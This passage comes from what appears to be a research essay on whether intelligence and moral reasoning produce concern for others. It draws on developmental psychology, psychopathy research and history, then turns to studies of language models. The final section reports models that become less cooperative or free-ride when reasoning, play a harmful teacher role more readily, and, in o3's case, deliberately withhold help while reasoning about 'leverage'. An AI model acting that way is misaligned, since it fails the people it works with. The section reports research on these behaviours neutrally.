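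Warneken and Tomasello's later review, *The roots of human altruism* (2009), reports that children help in this way from as early as 14 months, and that rewards make them less inclined to do so. If they were helping to get something, rewards should make them more inclined to help. Warneken and Tomasello also consider it very likely that children this young don't care about their reputation or about having favours returned, two motives that make adults' gifts to charity hard to interpret.

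Toddlers may help for reasons other than concern for the person, such as enjoying joining in with an adult or wanting to see an interrupted action completed. A toddler can hand someone a marker without caring how he feels, although Warneken and Tomasello cite earlier studies in which one- and two-year-olds sometimes tried to comfort a person who was crying. Helpfulness at this age also depends on how people treat the child. In 2014, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck found that young children were more willing to help an adult who had just played a simple back-and-forth game with them.

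Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees that humans had raised. All three fetched objects that their keeper couldn't reach, but they did not reliably help with other problems, such as physical obstacles. An outstretched arm makes a person's goal obvious, so the chimpanzees may have been willing to help with the other problems too but less able to see what the keeper needed. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) later found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward and even when helping took extra effort. Some animals that can't discuss what they ought to do are therefore willing to help, and better understanding lets a willing helper help in more situations.

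Some psychologists put more weight on teaching. *Intelligence and Moral Development* quotes Andrew Shtulman, who thinks that children's moral imagination starts out parochial and self-interested, and may stay that way without instruction. The experiments are compatible with this, since a toddler who picks up a marker for a stranger may still refuse to share her toys. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that people acquire normative thinking itself from their culture. But she also thinks that humans inherit a sociable temperament and a tendency to attend to faces and voices from birth. So even on her account, children do not reason their way from indifference to an interest in other people.

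### Whether infants prefer helpers

In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 28 infants a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. The infants were six or ten months old, too young to help anyone themselves. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When the infants could then choose between the two characters, 26 reached for the helper. This looked like evidence that people approve of kindness long before they can reason about it.

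Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) used animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of the 32 infants chose the helper. Hamlin then joined a much larger attempt by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Of those, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, about what we would expect if infants chose at random.

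Some of the 567 saw a comparison version that was not about helping. Even if only half saw the helper and hinderer, chance would move the result by about six percentage points either way. The study would very probably have detected a preference of 60 per cent, let alone the 93 per cent in the original experiment.

The preference may still appear under other conditions. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 infants a puppet show over a video call. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always returned it while another always ran off with it. Twenty-two of the infants then looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for 10.1 seconds on average compared with 6.6 for the other. But the preference became unreliable when one rabbit behaved out of character in one of five scenes. Woo and colleagues point out that the ManyBabies infants took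 part shortly after the COVID-19 lockdowns and may have been wary of unfamiliar experimenters.

In *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, Margoni and Tan (2026) combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers and estimated that 64 per cent prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly. They found no evidence that unpublished failures had distorted the estimate, but larger studies found smaller effects, so the true figure may well be lower. The evidence now supports a modest preference that depends on how researchers test for it, though the original hill experiment is no longer good evidence of this preference.

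Even a strong preference for the helper would not have shown that infants care about the climber, because a selfish infant would also benefit from staying close to someone helpful. Toddlers' own helping is better evidence of early concern, because the child does something for another person and gets nothing back.

### How parents' explanations build on empathy

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman argued that children's concern for others matures as they combine empathy with a better understanding of other people. Babies get upset when others are upset, without being clear about whose distress it is. Toddlers know that someone else is unhappy, but may offer whatever would comfort themselves. A four-year-old may still do this, for example by sending her own blanket to someone in the hospital. Later, children learn that other people need different things, and that someone who looks cheerful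 today may have a hard life.

Hoffman thought that parents strongly influence this process when a child has just hurt someone. Yavuz, Dys and Malti (2022) describe three kinds of discipline, which Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein distinguished in 1967. If a boy pushes a girl off a swing, his father could threaten to take away his toys (power assertion), or turn cold and refuse to speak to him (love withdrawal). He could also point out that the girl is crying because the push hurt her, which Hoffman called other-oriented induction.

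The explanation makes Leo think about the girl and his part in her pain, while threats mainly teach him to worry about his toys. His empathy makes her pain unpleasant for him, and knowing that he caused it turns the feeling into guilt. If this happens often enough, he may come to feel guilty at the thought of pushing someone, even when no adult is watching.

Yavuz and colleagues report that induction, sympathy and guilt are all related to helpful behaviour. Those links can't show that induction makes children kinder. Parents may explain more to children who are already sympathetic, because those children respond well to explanations.

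If Hoffman is right, reasoning contributes a lot to moral development, but it depends on feeling. Leo's father has told him only that pushing the girl hurts her. A boy who felt nothing at her pain could believe this and push her the next time he wanted to make her cry.

### Psychopathy, intelligence and moral judgement

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt, dishonesty, superficial charm and poor impulse control. Highly psychopathic people are not much less intelligent than average, though they should be if intelligence tended to produce concern for others. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found only a very small negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence. A supporter of convergence would predict a negative correlation, but one this weak means that many people are both intelligent and callous.

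Psychopathic people might still reason badly about morality in particular. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought they lacked a moral sense. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people to measure how much psychopathic people's moral judgement differs from other people's. It also analysed a smaller set of studies, with 4,294 people, on which moral concerns matter to participants.

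| What the studies measured | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several | 0.16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning, across all tests | 0.10 (not reliably different from zero) |
| P score on the Defining Issues Test | −0.22 |
| Concern about harm | −0.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −0.17 |
| Concern about loyalty | −0.07 (not reliably different from zero) |

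The correlation of 0.16 for moral decisions is small, and it doesn't show a failure to understand morality, because utilitarians would usually make the same sacrifice. The correlation of 0.10 for moral reasoning accounts for 1 per cent of the variation. Both figures may be too high, since the average correlation across both kinds of test was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

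In the five studies that reported P scores, more psychopathic people gave noticeably less weight to postconventional considerations such as rights. But someone could understand an argument about rights and still rank it low because rights don't matter to him.

Most of the participants were students or members of the public who filled in personality questionnaires. Fewer than a tenth belonged to the forensic samples, where severe psychopathy is more common. Marshall and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of sample, but they had too few forensic studies to settle the question.

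Studies of offenders suggest much the same. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups judged them similarly. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. However, Marshall and colleagues enter the study in their analysis as a correlation of 0.02 among 32 people, a sample too small to exclude a true correlation of 0.3.

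In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 offenders to separate moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, the distinction Turiel found in small children. An offender who wants to look good might call every act a serious wrong, so the researchers used a forced-choice format to make this strategy less useful. Offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but their IQ helped explain it. In an earlier study of 222 inmates, Aharoni and colleagues had found that more psychopathic men expressed less concern about harm and fairness. Together, the studies suggest that intelligence helps offenders identify moral wrongs, while psychopathy affects how much those wrongs matter to them.

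Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) likewise conclude that studies of explicit moral judgement have not found consistent deficits in psychopaths. But some of the tasks are very easy. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that psychopathic people often do as well as others at classifying items such as "theft" and "charity" as morally right or wrong. That takes only a basic knowledge of social rules, and they may also have learned which answers other people approve of.

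### Injuries to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence, because doctors can often tell when they happened. In a 1999 study, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two people who had prefrontal damage from infancy. Both had normal intelligence, but they grew up to steal, and punishment did not deter them.

They also reasoned poorly about morality. When Anderson and colleagues gave them Kohlberg's dilemmas, they answered at the preconventional level and thought mostly about how to avoid punishment. They also had trouble working out how to settle ordinary social conflicts.

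People who suffer similar damage as adults can also begin to behave badly, but they usually keep their moral knowledge. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested one such man in 1991. His personal life had fallen apart after an operation on a brain tumour, yet in the laboratory he reasoned normally about social and moral problems.

The timing of the injury seems to explain the difference. The man in the 1991 study grew up with an intact prefrontal cortex, so he had already learned the rules when he lost much of his ability to live by them. Anderson's two patients had to learn the rules after their injuries. But two patients are very few, and brain injuries are never identical, so the difference in moral reasoning may have had other causes.

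### Whether caring and moral understanding develop separately

One interpretation of this evidence is that caring about others is separate from understanding morality, so a person can understand morality perfectly well without caring. The offenders who knew right from wrong fit this interpretation, as does the man who kept his moral knowledge after his operation. The meta-analysis fits it too, because psychopathy was linked more strongly to weak concern about harm than to poor moral reasoning overall. Toddlers show the opposite combination, since they help people without being able to say why they should.

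If this is right, a reasoner could become extremely good at moral judgement without becoming any more benevolent. That would break the link between moral reasoning and care that the convergence claim relies on.

Alternatively, psychopathy may involve a deficit in learning. People who barely react to others' distress, or to punishment, may miss much of what most children learn, and so end up with a shallower understanding of morality as well as less concern for others. Full moral competence and concern would then develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton has based an argument about intelligence and goals on deficits of this kind. Anderson's patients are the best evidence for the learning account. The low P scores also fit it, if they reflect weak understanding and not just different priorities.

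Some findings about emotion also fit Hoffman's account, which implies that a child who isn't troubled by a victim's pain will learn less from an explanation of it. In a small 1995 study, James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders were less likely than other offenders to say that an act was wrong because it hurt someone. Mary Rothbart and colleagues found in 1994 that more fearful infants showed more guilt and shame at ages six and seven, according to their parents.

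The tests that psychopathic people pass may be too easy to reveal this kind of deficit. A man can know that theft is wrong and still fail to notice that he has humiliated a friend, or fail to see why an apology would help. Marshall and colleagues recommend testing people on more realistic problems, such as whether to cheat on a partner. If highly psychopathic people did much worse on these problems, even when they tried hard and had normal IQs, the learning view would be considerably stronger.

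The evidence so far favours a mixed answer. Adults can clearly keep much of their moral knowledge without the usual motivation to act on it. It is less clear that anyone could acquire the full range of moral understanding without ever having cared about other people, since the man in the 1991 study learned his morals before his injury.

Neither Anderson's patients nor the typical psychopath is a good model of a highly capable agent without concern for others. Anderson's patients also ignored the future consequences of their decisions for themselves, and psychopathy includes poor impulse control. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes skill at planning, and people who keep wrecking their own plans lack some of that skill whatever their IQ. A defender of convergence can therefore say that their deficit is partly one of intelligence in this broader sense.

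People who are callous but not impulsive are the better comparison. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders that separated these traits. The more callous men appealed to advanced moral reasons more often, while the more impulsive and irresponsible men did so less often. With so few men, this could easily be chance, but if callousness itself held back moral reasoning, we would expect the opposite.

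Even a large study that confirmed the learning view would leave open whether understanding morality makes someone care about others. If children need concern for others to learn morality fully, a reasoner that started without concern would understand morality less well, but filling the gaps in its understanding might not make it care. To show that better understanding produces concern, researchers would have to teach callous people the moral distinctions they miss, and then find that they had begun to help others when no one was watching and they had nothing to gain.

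## Whether reasoning has widened moral concern over generations

Toddlers help people before they can argue about what is right, so reasoning probably doesn't create concern for others. But it may extend that concern to more people. Respected thinkers once defended the enslavement of foreigners, and today almost every country outlaws slavery. If reasoning caused changes like this, history would provide some of the support for the convergence claim that studies of individuals don't provide.

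### Singer's escalator

The best-known argument that reasoning widens moral concern is in Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer starts from the fact that our ancestors lived in groups before they could reason. Like other social animals, they looked after relatives and returned favours. Once they could talk, they could also ask one another to justify what they did.

Suppose a woman takes nuts that someone else in her tribe gathered, but says nobody may take hers. The others ask why the two cases differ. They won't accept "because I gain", so she needs a reason the whole group could accept. A warrior might say that good fighters deserve more nuts. He may believe this only because he fights well, but he has committed himself to a rule that gives anyone who fights as well the same claim, and that entitles him to fewer nuts when he gets old and slow.

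People who are used to justifying their actions to others in their tribe can also ask whether the tribe's treatment of outsiders is justified. If "it benefits me" doesn't justify an act within the tribe, it is hard to see why "it benefits us" should justify one against outsiders. Singer concludes that a consistent reasoner will come to see the interests of people in other societies as no less important than those of people in her own, and will eventually include animals. He limits this concern to creatures that can feel, because nothing we do can matter to something that can't, such as a tree.

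Singer compares this process to an escalator. The people who first counted with notches on a stick did not know that counting would lead to square roots, but each step followed from the last.

One of his historical examples is the law of inheritance. In France, the state once confiscated a foreigner's property when he died. The revolutionary assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the new right to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same right, and France removed that limit in 1819. Singer's argument predicts change in this direction, but a country that wants foreigners to settle and invest also has a selfish reason to make the same change.

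Consistency alone doesn't lead people to equal concern for everyone. A patriot can say that everyone should put their own country first, which treats all countries alike and still lets her favour hers. Singer discusses a similar rule for individuals, that everyone should pursue their own interests. He grants that it isn't self-contradictory, but asks why any group would adopt a principle that could be disastrous for its members. The patriot's rule could be disastrous for people in weaker countries, but that gives her a reason to drop it only if she cares about them or needs their agreement.

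The argument also applies only to people who are trying to justify themselves to others, so someone indifferent to justification can ignore it. Singer accepts this. He notes that some criminals reason brilliantly, and that a person could consistently make self-interest her only real principle and use moral arguments just to impress people. He thinks most people don't live this way because their sympathy for others and close ties to a community make constant hypocrisy uncomfortable. They also dislike contradictions between what they profess and what they do, though often not enough to change their behaviour.

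Singer expects that rational beings in a remote galaxy would also develop standards that tend towards impartiality, if they were social. A solitary reasoner, or one powerful enough to ignore everyone else's objections, would have much less reason to start giving justifications.

### Rising test scores and falling violence

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker used Singer's escalator to help explain why violence has declined. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. Pinker argues that as people got better at abstract thinking, they found it easier to step outside their own point of view, which made them less willing to accept violence.

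Flynn recalled asking his father, who was born in 1885 and held racist views, how he would feel if he woke up one morning with black skin. His father replied that the question was stupid because nobody had ever woken up black. A person who won't consider a hypothetical case can't use it to check whether his views are fair.

Pinker treats reasoning as one cause among several, including stronger states, trade, the growing influence of women, and reading and travel that acquainted people with other lives. His evidence for reasoning's role includes findings that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes and cooperate more in repeated games, but foresight can explain much of that.

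The timing of changes in murder rates also doesn't fit well with the idea that better reasoning widened moral concern. In England, the murder rate fell by about 90% between the late Middle Ages and 1800, long before intelligence tests existed. Pinker himself attributes that fall mainly to states and commerce. The American murder rate then doubled between 1960 and 1980, while intelligence test scores were still rising.

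The correlations among individuals allow a rough estimate of how much the Flynn effect could have improved conduct. The gain of thirty points over a century equals Nadia's advantage over the average person, and would improve conduct by only about 0.11 standard deviations if it worked through moral reasoning alone. A shift that small could still matter at the extremes. If conduct follows a bell curve and only the worst 1 person in 740 commits serious violence, moving the whole curve up by 0.11 standard deviations would reduce the number of such people by about 30 per cent, which is still much smaller than the earlier fall in England. The estimate may be badly wrong, because a correlation among people alive at the same time need not hold between generations.

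Incomes, schooling, trade and policing also increased during the twentieth century in most of the countries where IQ scores rose. Even refrigerator ownership would track the decline in violence about as well as IQ does. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries where scores began to rise at different times. If violence tended to fall soon after scores rose, even among countries with similar incomes and policing, Pinker's explanation that better reasoning reduced violence would be much stronger.

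### Falling scores on the Defining Issues Test

American students' scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a measure of moral reasoning, have fallen. If people had been getting better at moral reasoning, these scores should have risen along with IQ scores.

Muriel Bebeau taught ethics to dental students at the University of Minnesota. In *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (2008), she describes noticing that new classes seemed to score lower on the DIT than earlier ones, despite having better grades. She and the psychologist Stephen Thoma then examined national samples from the previous thirty years and found that scores had declined. The mix of institutions in those samples had changed over time, so they also looked at two universities that had used the test for many years. Scores had dropped among college students at a southern university and among new professional students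 at a midwestern one. At both, students had come to give more weight to personal interest.

Duquesne University's *Millennials Demonstrate Poorer Moral Reasoning Than Past Generations* describes a similar comparison by James Weber and Dawn Elm. In earlier studies, baby boomers at college used principled reasoning about 42 per cent of the time, Generation X 37 per cent and millennials 31 per cent. In Weber and Elm's own sample of millennials, the figure was below 25 per cent. PsyPost's *New study finds journalists score far lower in moral reasoning* (2019) reports a decline outside college too, with 171 American journalists doing much worse on the DIT than journalists had 13 years before.

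Later data show no clear recovery. *Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) analysed 73,740 people who took the revised test between 2011 and 2020. Scores generally rose with education, but not consistently. *A cross-sectional study of undergraduates' ethical reasoning skills* (TerMaat, Williams and Wentworth, 2023) gives the average P scores from this data as 31.1 for first-year college students and 37.2 for final-year students. If Weber and Elm's figures are on a comparable scale, the drop from baby boomers to millennials is almost twice the difference between those two groups of students. In autumn 2024, 106 new students at Doane University in Nebraska averaged 29.2. *Baseline Results for The Impact of the Liberal Arts* (TerMaat, Wentworth and Williams, 2025) found that this was not reliably below the earlier average, and one small college can't show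 a national trend.

Bebeau links the decline to other signs that young Americans have become more self-focused. The test may also be partly responsible. Its original dilemmas date from the early 1970s, when many students were arguing about rights and authority, and scores are related to political outlook. Colleges now admit a larger share of young people, which could lower the average, but this can't easily explain why dental students with better grades than their predecessors scored lower.

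The DIT and IQ trends can both be genuine, because the largest IQ gains came on tests of abstract patterns, and scores on those tests don't seem to predict moral reasoning. But Pinker's explanation requires that people became better at moral reasoning, and if so, the rise in IQ scores is poor evidence that they did.

Lower DIT scores don't mean that people treat each other worse. Columbia Magazine's *Is America in Moral Decline?* describes research by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, who regard the moral decline that many Americans perceive as "an imaginary trend". The American murder rate fell by more than 40 per cent between 1991 and 2008, during much of the period in which DIT scores were dropping. College students commit few murders, so their scores might not help much to explain that fall. Still, something other than the kind of reasoning the DIT measures must have made the country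 safer.

### Whether agreement is a sign of truth

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (2016) that values have become more liberal throughout human history. Societies with very different traditions have turned against slavery and torture, and many have extended political rights to women. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and that people are gradually recognising this. If he is right, capable reasoners from different starting points should tend to reach the same moral views.

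In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster replies that the record fits better with the view that no moral facts exist independently of what people think. One difficulty for Huemer is that societies haven't reached their views independently. If ten witnesses agree because nine of them listened to the first, their agreement counts for little more than one person's word. Liberal countries were often rich and powerful, and others copied them, traded with them or lived under their rule. Business suits also spread around the world in this period, but that isn't evidence that they are objectively the correct thing to wear.

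Liberal rules also have practical advantages. Merchants of different religions can trade more easily if neither group may persecute the other, and a country that lets women work and study has more skilled workers. Societies could therefore converge on liberal rules because they suit modern economies, without anyone discovering a moral truth or caring more about strangers.

Huemer can answer that reformers often acted against their own interests, which is hard to explain if people only wanted what was useful. This is a good point about the reformers, but it is less convincing about the much larger number of people who accepted a reform once it was law.

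### Educated people who led atrocities

In January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded the force that shot more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar in Kyiv in September 1941. Khieu Samphan earned a doctorate in economics in Paris before he became head of state under the Khmer Rouge, whose rule killed more than 1.5 million Cambodians.

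These cases don't show that education makes people cruel. Modern governments, whatever their policies, recruit educated people for senior posts, and educated people also resisted. Kurt Huber, who taught philosophy in Munich, wrote a leaflet against the Nazis, and the regime executed him for it in 1943.

The men at Wannsee show that years of training in argument can leave a person willing to organise mass murder. Some better reasoners might have rejected Nazi racial theory because it was false, as a supporter of convergence may point out, but correcting a false belief about a group of people doesn't make anyone care what happens to them. The men also fit Singer's account uncomfortably well, because they had to give reasons acceptable to their colleagues but not to the people they planned to kill.

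### Reasoning joined to feeling and trust

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Joshua May take a position between Singer's confidence in reasoning and Haidt's doubts about it. They think reasoning contributes to moral progress when it works with emotion and under the right social conditions. Sometimes people apply a general principle to a new case. They may also notice that they treat similar cases differently and can't justify it, as when someone who loves her dog starts to question how she treats pigs. And they take the views and behaviour of people they trust as evidence of what is right. Kumar and May argue that these kinds of reasoning have helped change attitudes and behaviour on gay rights, charity and meat, especially among people who trust and respect each other.

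This fits the evidence better than the idea that reasoning works alone, but it gives less support to convergence on benevolence. People can learn bad norms from those they trust as easily as good ones. Opponents can also reach consistency by changing their views in opposite directions. Someone who sees no relevant difference between dogs and pigs could stop eating pork or stop worrying about dogs, depending largely on what she already feels.

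The abolition of slavery shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of argument. Hermann's *The dynamics of moral progress* uses it to argue that changes in belief and institutions are closely connected. In Britain, abolitionists published arguments and testimony, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Enslaved people in the Caribbean rebelled, which made slavery more dangerous and expensive to maintain. Educated people also argued for slavery. John C. Calhoun, an American senator who had studied at Yale, called it "a positive good" in 1837.

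Still, reasoning seems to have changed some individuals, including Thomas Clarkson, who became an important campaigner against the slave trade. In 1785, while preparing for a career in the Church, he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, but what he read about the slave trade horrified him. He won, and on the road to London he decided that if his essay was true, somebody had to end the trade. He spent much of the next two decades collecting evidence and organising campaigners, until Parliament banned the trade in 1807. His reasoning may not have been enough without that horror, since a cleverer student who felt nothing about the evidence could have won the prize with a better essay and still gone into the Church.

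## Moral reasoning and conduct in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a useful second population in which to compare ability, moral reasoning and conduct, because researchers can experiment on them in ways they can't with a human life. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times, switch its step-by-step reasoning on and off, or train it on new examples and see how its behaviour changes. No comparable experiment could show what Thomas Clarkson would have done without his horror at the slave trade.

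A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which includes much of what people have written about right and wrong. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions, help users and avoid causing harm, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Developers use the term "alignment training" for the part of this later training that concerns good behaviour.

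### Language models at the top of Kohlberg's scale

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug, the runaway trolley and an overcrowded lifeboat. They asked each question directly, then with an instruction to reason step by step, and then with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models sorted the more than 600 responses into Kohlberg's stages.

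| Stage | Share of model responses | Kasat and colleagues' estimate for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models gave postconventional answers 86 per cent of the time, while few people reach those stages. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.52 between a model's size and its average stage. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. The differences were also small, since every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00. Ministral 8B, one of the smallest, averaged 5.17, almost the same as GPT-4o's 5.22. Asking the models for a philosopher's answer made no reliable difference.

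Kasat and colleagues suggest that these results are "moral ventriloquism". On this view, alignment training has taught the models to use the language of mature moral reasoners without the development that leads people to use it. One of their reasons is that each model scored about the same on every dilemma, whereas people's stages vary with the subject. Another is that some models' choices did not match their arguments. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B showed the largest mismatches, giving stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to fit stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning, and choices and reasons agreed fairly well across all the models.

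Neither reason is very strong. A person who had thought hard about rights and fairness might also reason at stage 5 about all six dilemmas, so steady scores can't distinguish understanding from imitation. The mismatches are more interesting, but Kohlberg's scheme doesn't assign stages to choices, so whether a choice fits a principle is partly the scorer's opinion. The models also only stated their choices, and none had to give anything up to act on them.

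The scores are also doubtful. The judges were language models that had been through alignment training, which may have biased them towards principled-sounding language. They put 31 per cent of responses at stage 6, which Kohlberg had dropped from his scoring manual. The human figures are round estimates, and one of the sources Kasat and colleagues cite for them is the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not score their answers by stage.

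The choice of dilemmas may matter even more. Textbooks have printed the Heinz dilemma for decades, often with sample answers for each stage, so the models' training data very probably includes top-scoring answers. A model could score well by imitating them. High scores are therefore poor evidence that a model reasons well about morality, though it may be doing more than repeating phrases.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, avoided some of these problems. They built 88 new dilemmas about school and university teaching, asked 14 models to answer as a teacher would, and had nine human experts assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's three levels, where level 2 is conventional and level 3 is postconventional. DeepSeek-R1, which averaged stage 5.33 on the famous dilemmas, averaged level 1.97 on the new ones in English. The results also depended heavily on language, with DeepSeek-V3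 averaging 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese. Since the model was the same, its scores must partly reflect how people write about teaching in each language.

### Separating ability from training

Suppose a developer releases a small model and, a year later, a much more capable one that lies less and refuses more harmful requests. During that year, the developer has also collected better examples of good conduct and corrected faults that users complained about. Comparing the two models therefore can't show whether greater ability or these changes improved the behaviour. The same problem arises if the new model behaves worse, since the developer may have rewarded it for winning games or finishing tasks by any means.

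Researchers can learn more by changing how well a model works through a problem while keeping its training the same. They can do this with models that let users switch reasoning on or off. When Jiang and colleagues switched reasoning on in Qwen3-235B, its average moral level in English rose from 2.68 to 2.81, equivalent to moving up one level on about 11 of the 88 dilemmas.

They also tested how the model replied to a student when a user had told it to play a bad teacher, such as one who was lazy, offensive or willing to grant students' improper requests. Turning reasoning on, which had improved the model's moral arguments, raised the number of harmful replies from 68 to 89 out of 100. Among the 25 replies that involved improper requests, the number of harmful ones rose from 0 to 14.

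The user had asked for a bad teacher, and reasoning seems to have helped the model play that role. This doesn't mean that reasoning made the model malicious, but if better reasoning reliably led to better conduct, the model should have become more likely to refuse.

### Reasoning models in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether reasoning makes models more or less cooperative. In one game, each of four players has 100 points to keep or contribute. The contributions are doubled and split equally among the four, so a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, while the other three get 50 each. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 200.

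GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 when Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half. The content of the steps may partly explain the drop to 33. GPT-4o had written them itself, and one of its lists ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which a player could give up 100 points so that the other player received 200.

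| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 of 100 | o1: 16 of 100 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 of 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 of 100 | R1: 0 of 100 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 of 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking: 96 of 100 |

The large drops in cooperation at OpenAI and Google may not be due to reasoning alone, because GPT-4o and o1 were also trained differently, as were the two Gemini models. Anthropic's row is the fairest test because it covers one model with extended thinking off and on, and cooperation hardly changed. The 15-step experiment also used a single model, but its cooperation fell sharply. Reasoning can therefore make a model less cooperative, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

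The reasoning models were not simply selfish. In the dictator game, where a selfish player gives nothing, o1 gave away 42 of its 100 points on average and DeepSeek's R1 gave 28. GPT-4o gave 50. One explanation for the reasoning models' defection in the prisoner's dilemma is that the game is a standard exam question in game theory, with defection as the textbook answer, and a model trained to solve problems may treat it as an exam question.

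People who reason well cooperate more in long games because they can see that cooperation will benefit them. But over ten rounds of the four-player game, groups made up entirely of o1 contributed only about 20 per cent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much as groups of GPT-4o. Li and Shirado had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may have treated each round as if it might be the last.

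Other studies found similar behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models became free-riders in games like the four-player one. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help that they could have given at no loss to themselves. One of them, OpenAI's o3, used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, which suggests that it withheld help on purpose rather than because it misunderstood the task.

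Results for newer models are mixed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models defected almost every time in single-round games, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the models that defected were also following instructions. When the same models could agree on binding payments to one another, they achieved about 80 per cent of the gains available from full cooperation, so they could recognise when cooperation would benefit them.

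de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The newer reasoning models cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time, about as often as Claude 3.5 (57 per cent) and more often than GPT-4o (43 per cent). So the sharp fall in the earlier study is not a general law about reasoning models.

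The newer models also understood the games better. De Melo and colleagues included a game in which cooperating is the more profitable choice whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated in it only about 60 per cent of the time, and the newer ones always did. But in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, with a partner who had been generous throughout, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, though both understood the game. The last round best separates goodwill from self-interest, and Claude can't have been cooperating for the sake of later rounds, since none were left.

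### Similar skill, different conduct

The largest comparison of this kind is Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and tests of how well a player anticipates others. The models were fairly similar at coordinating with other players, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of how far it would cooperate and trust others than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

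Cooperation also changed in opposite directions as developers improved their models. It fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. If greater ability alone made models more or less cooperative, cooperation should have changed in the same direction at both companies.

Anthropic's leading models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for its cheaper, less capable Haiku models. This difference would be expected if capable reasoners converge on benevolence, but Anthropic may also have given its leading models more or better alignment training.

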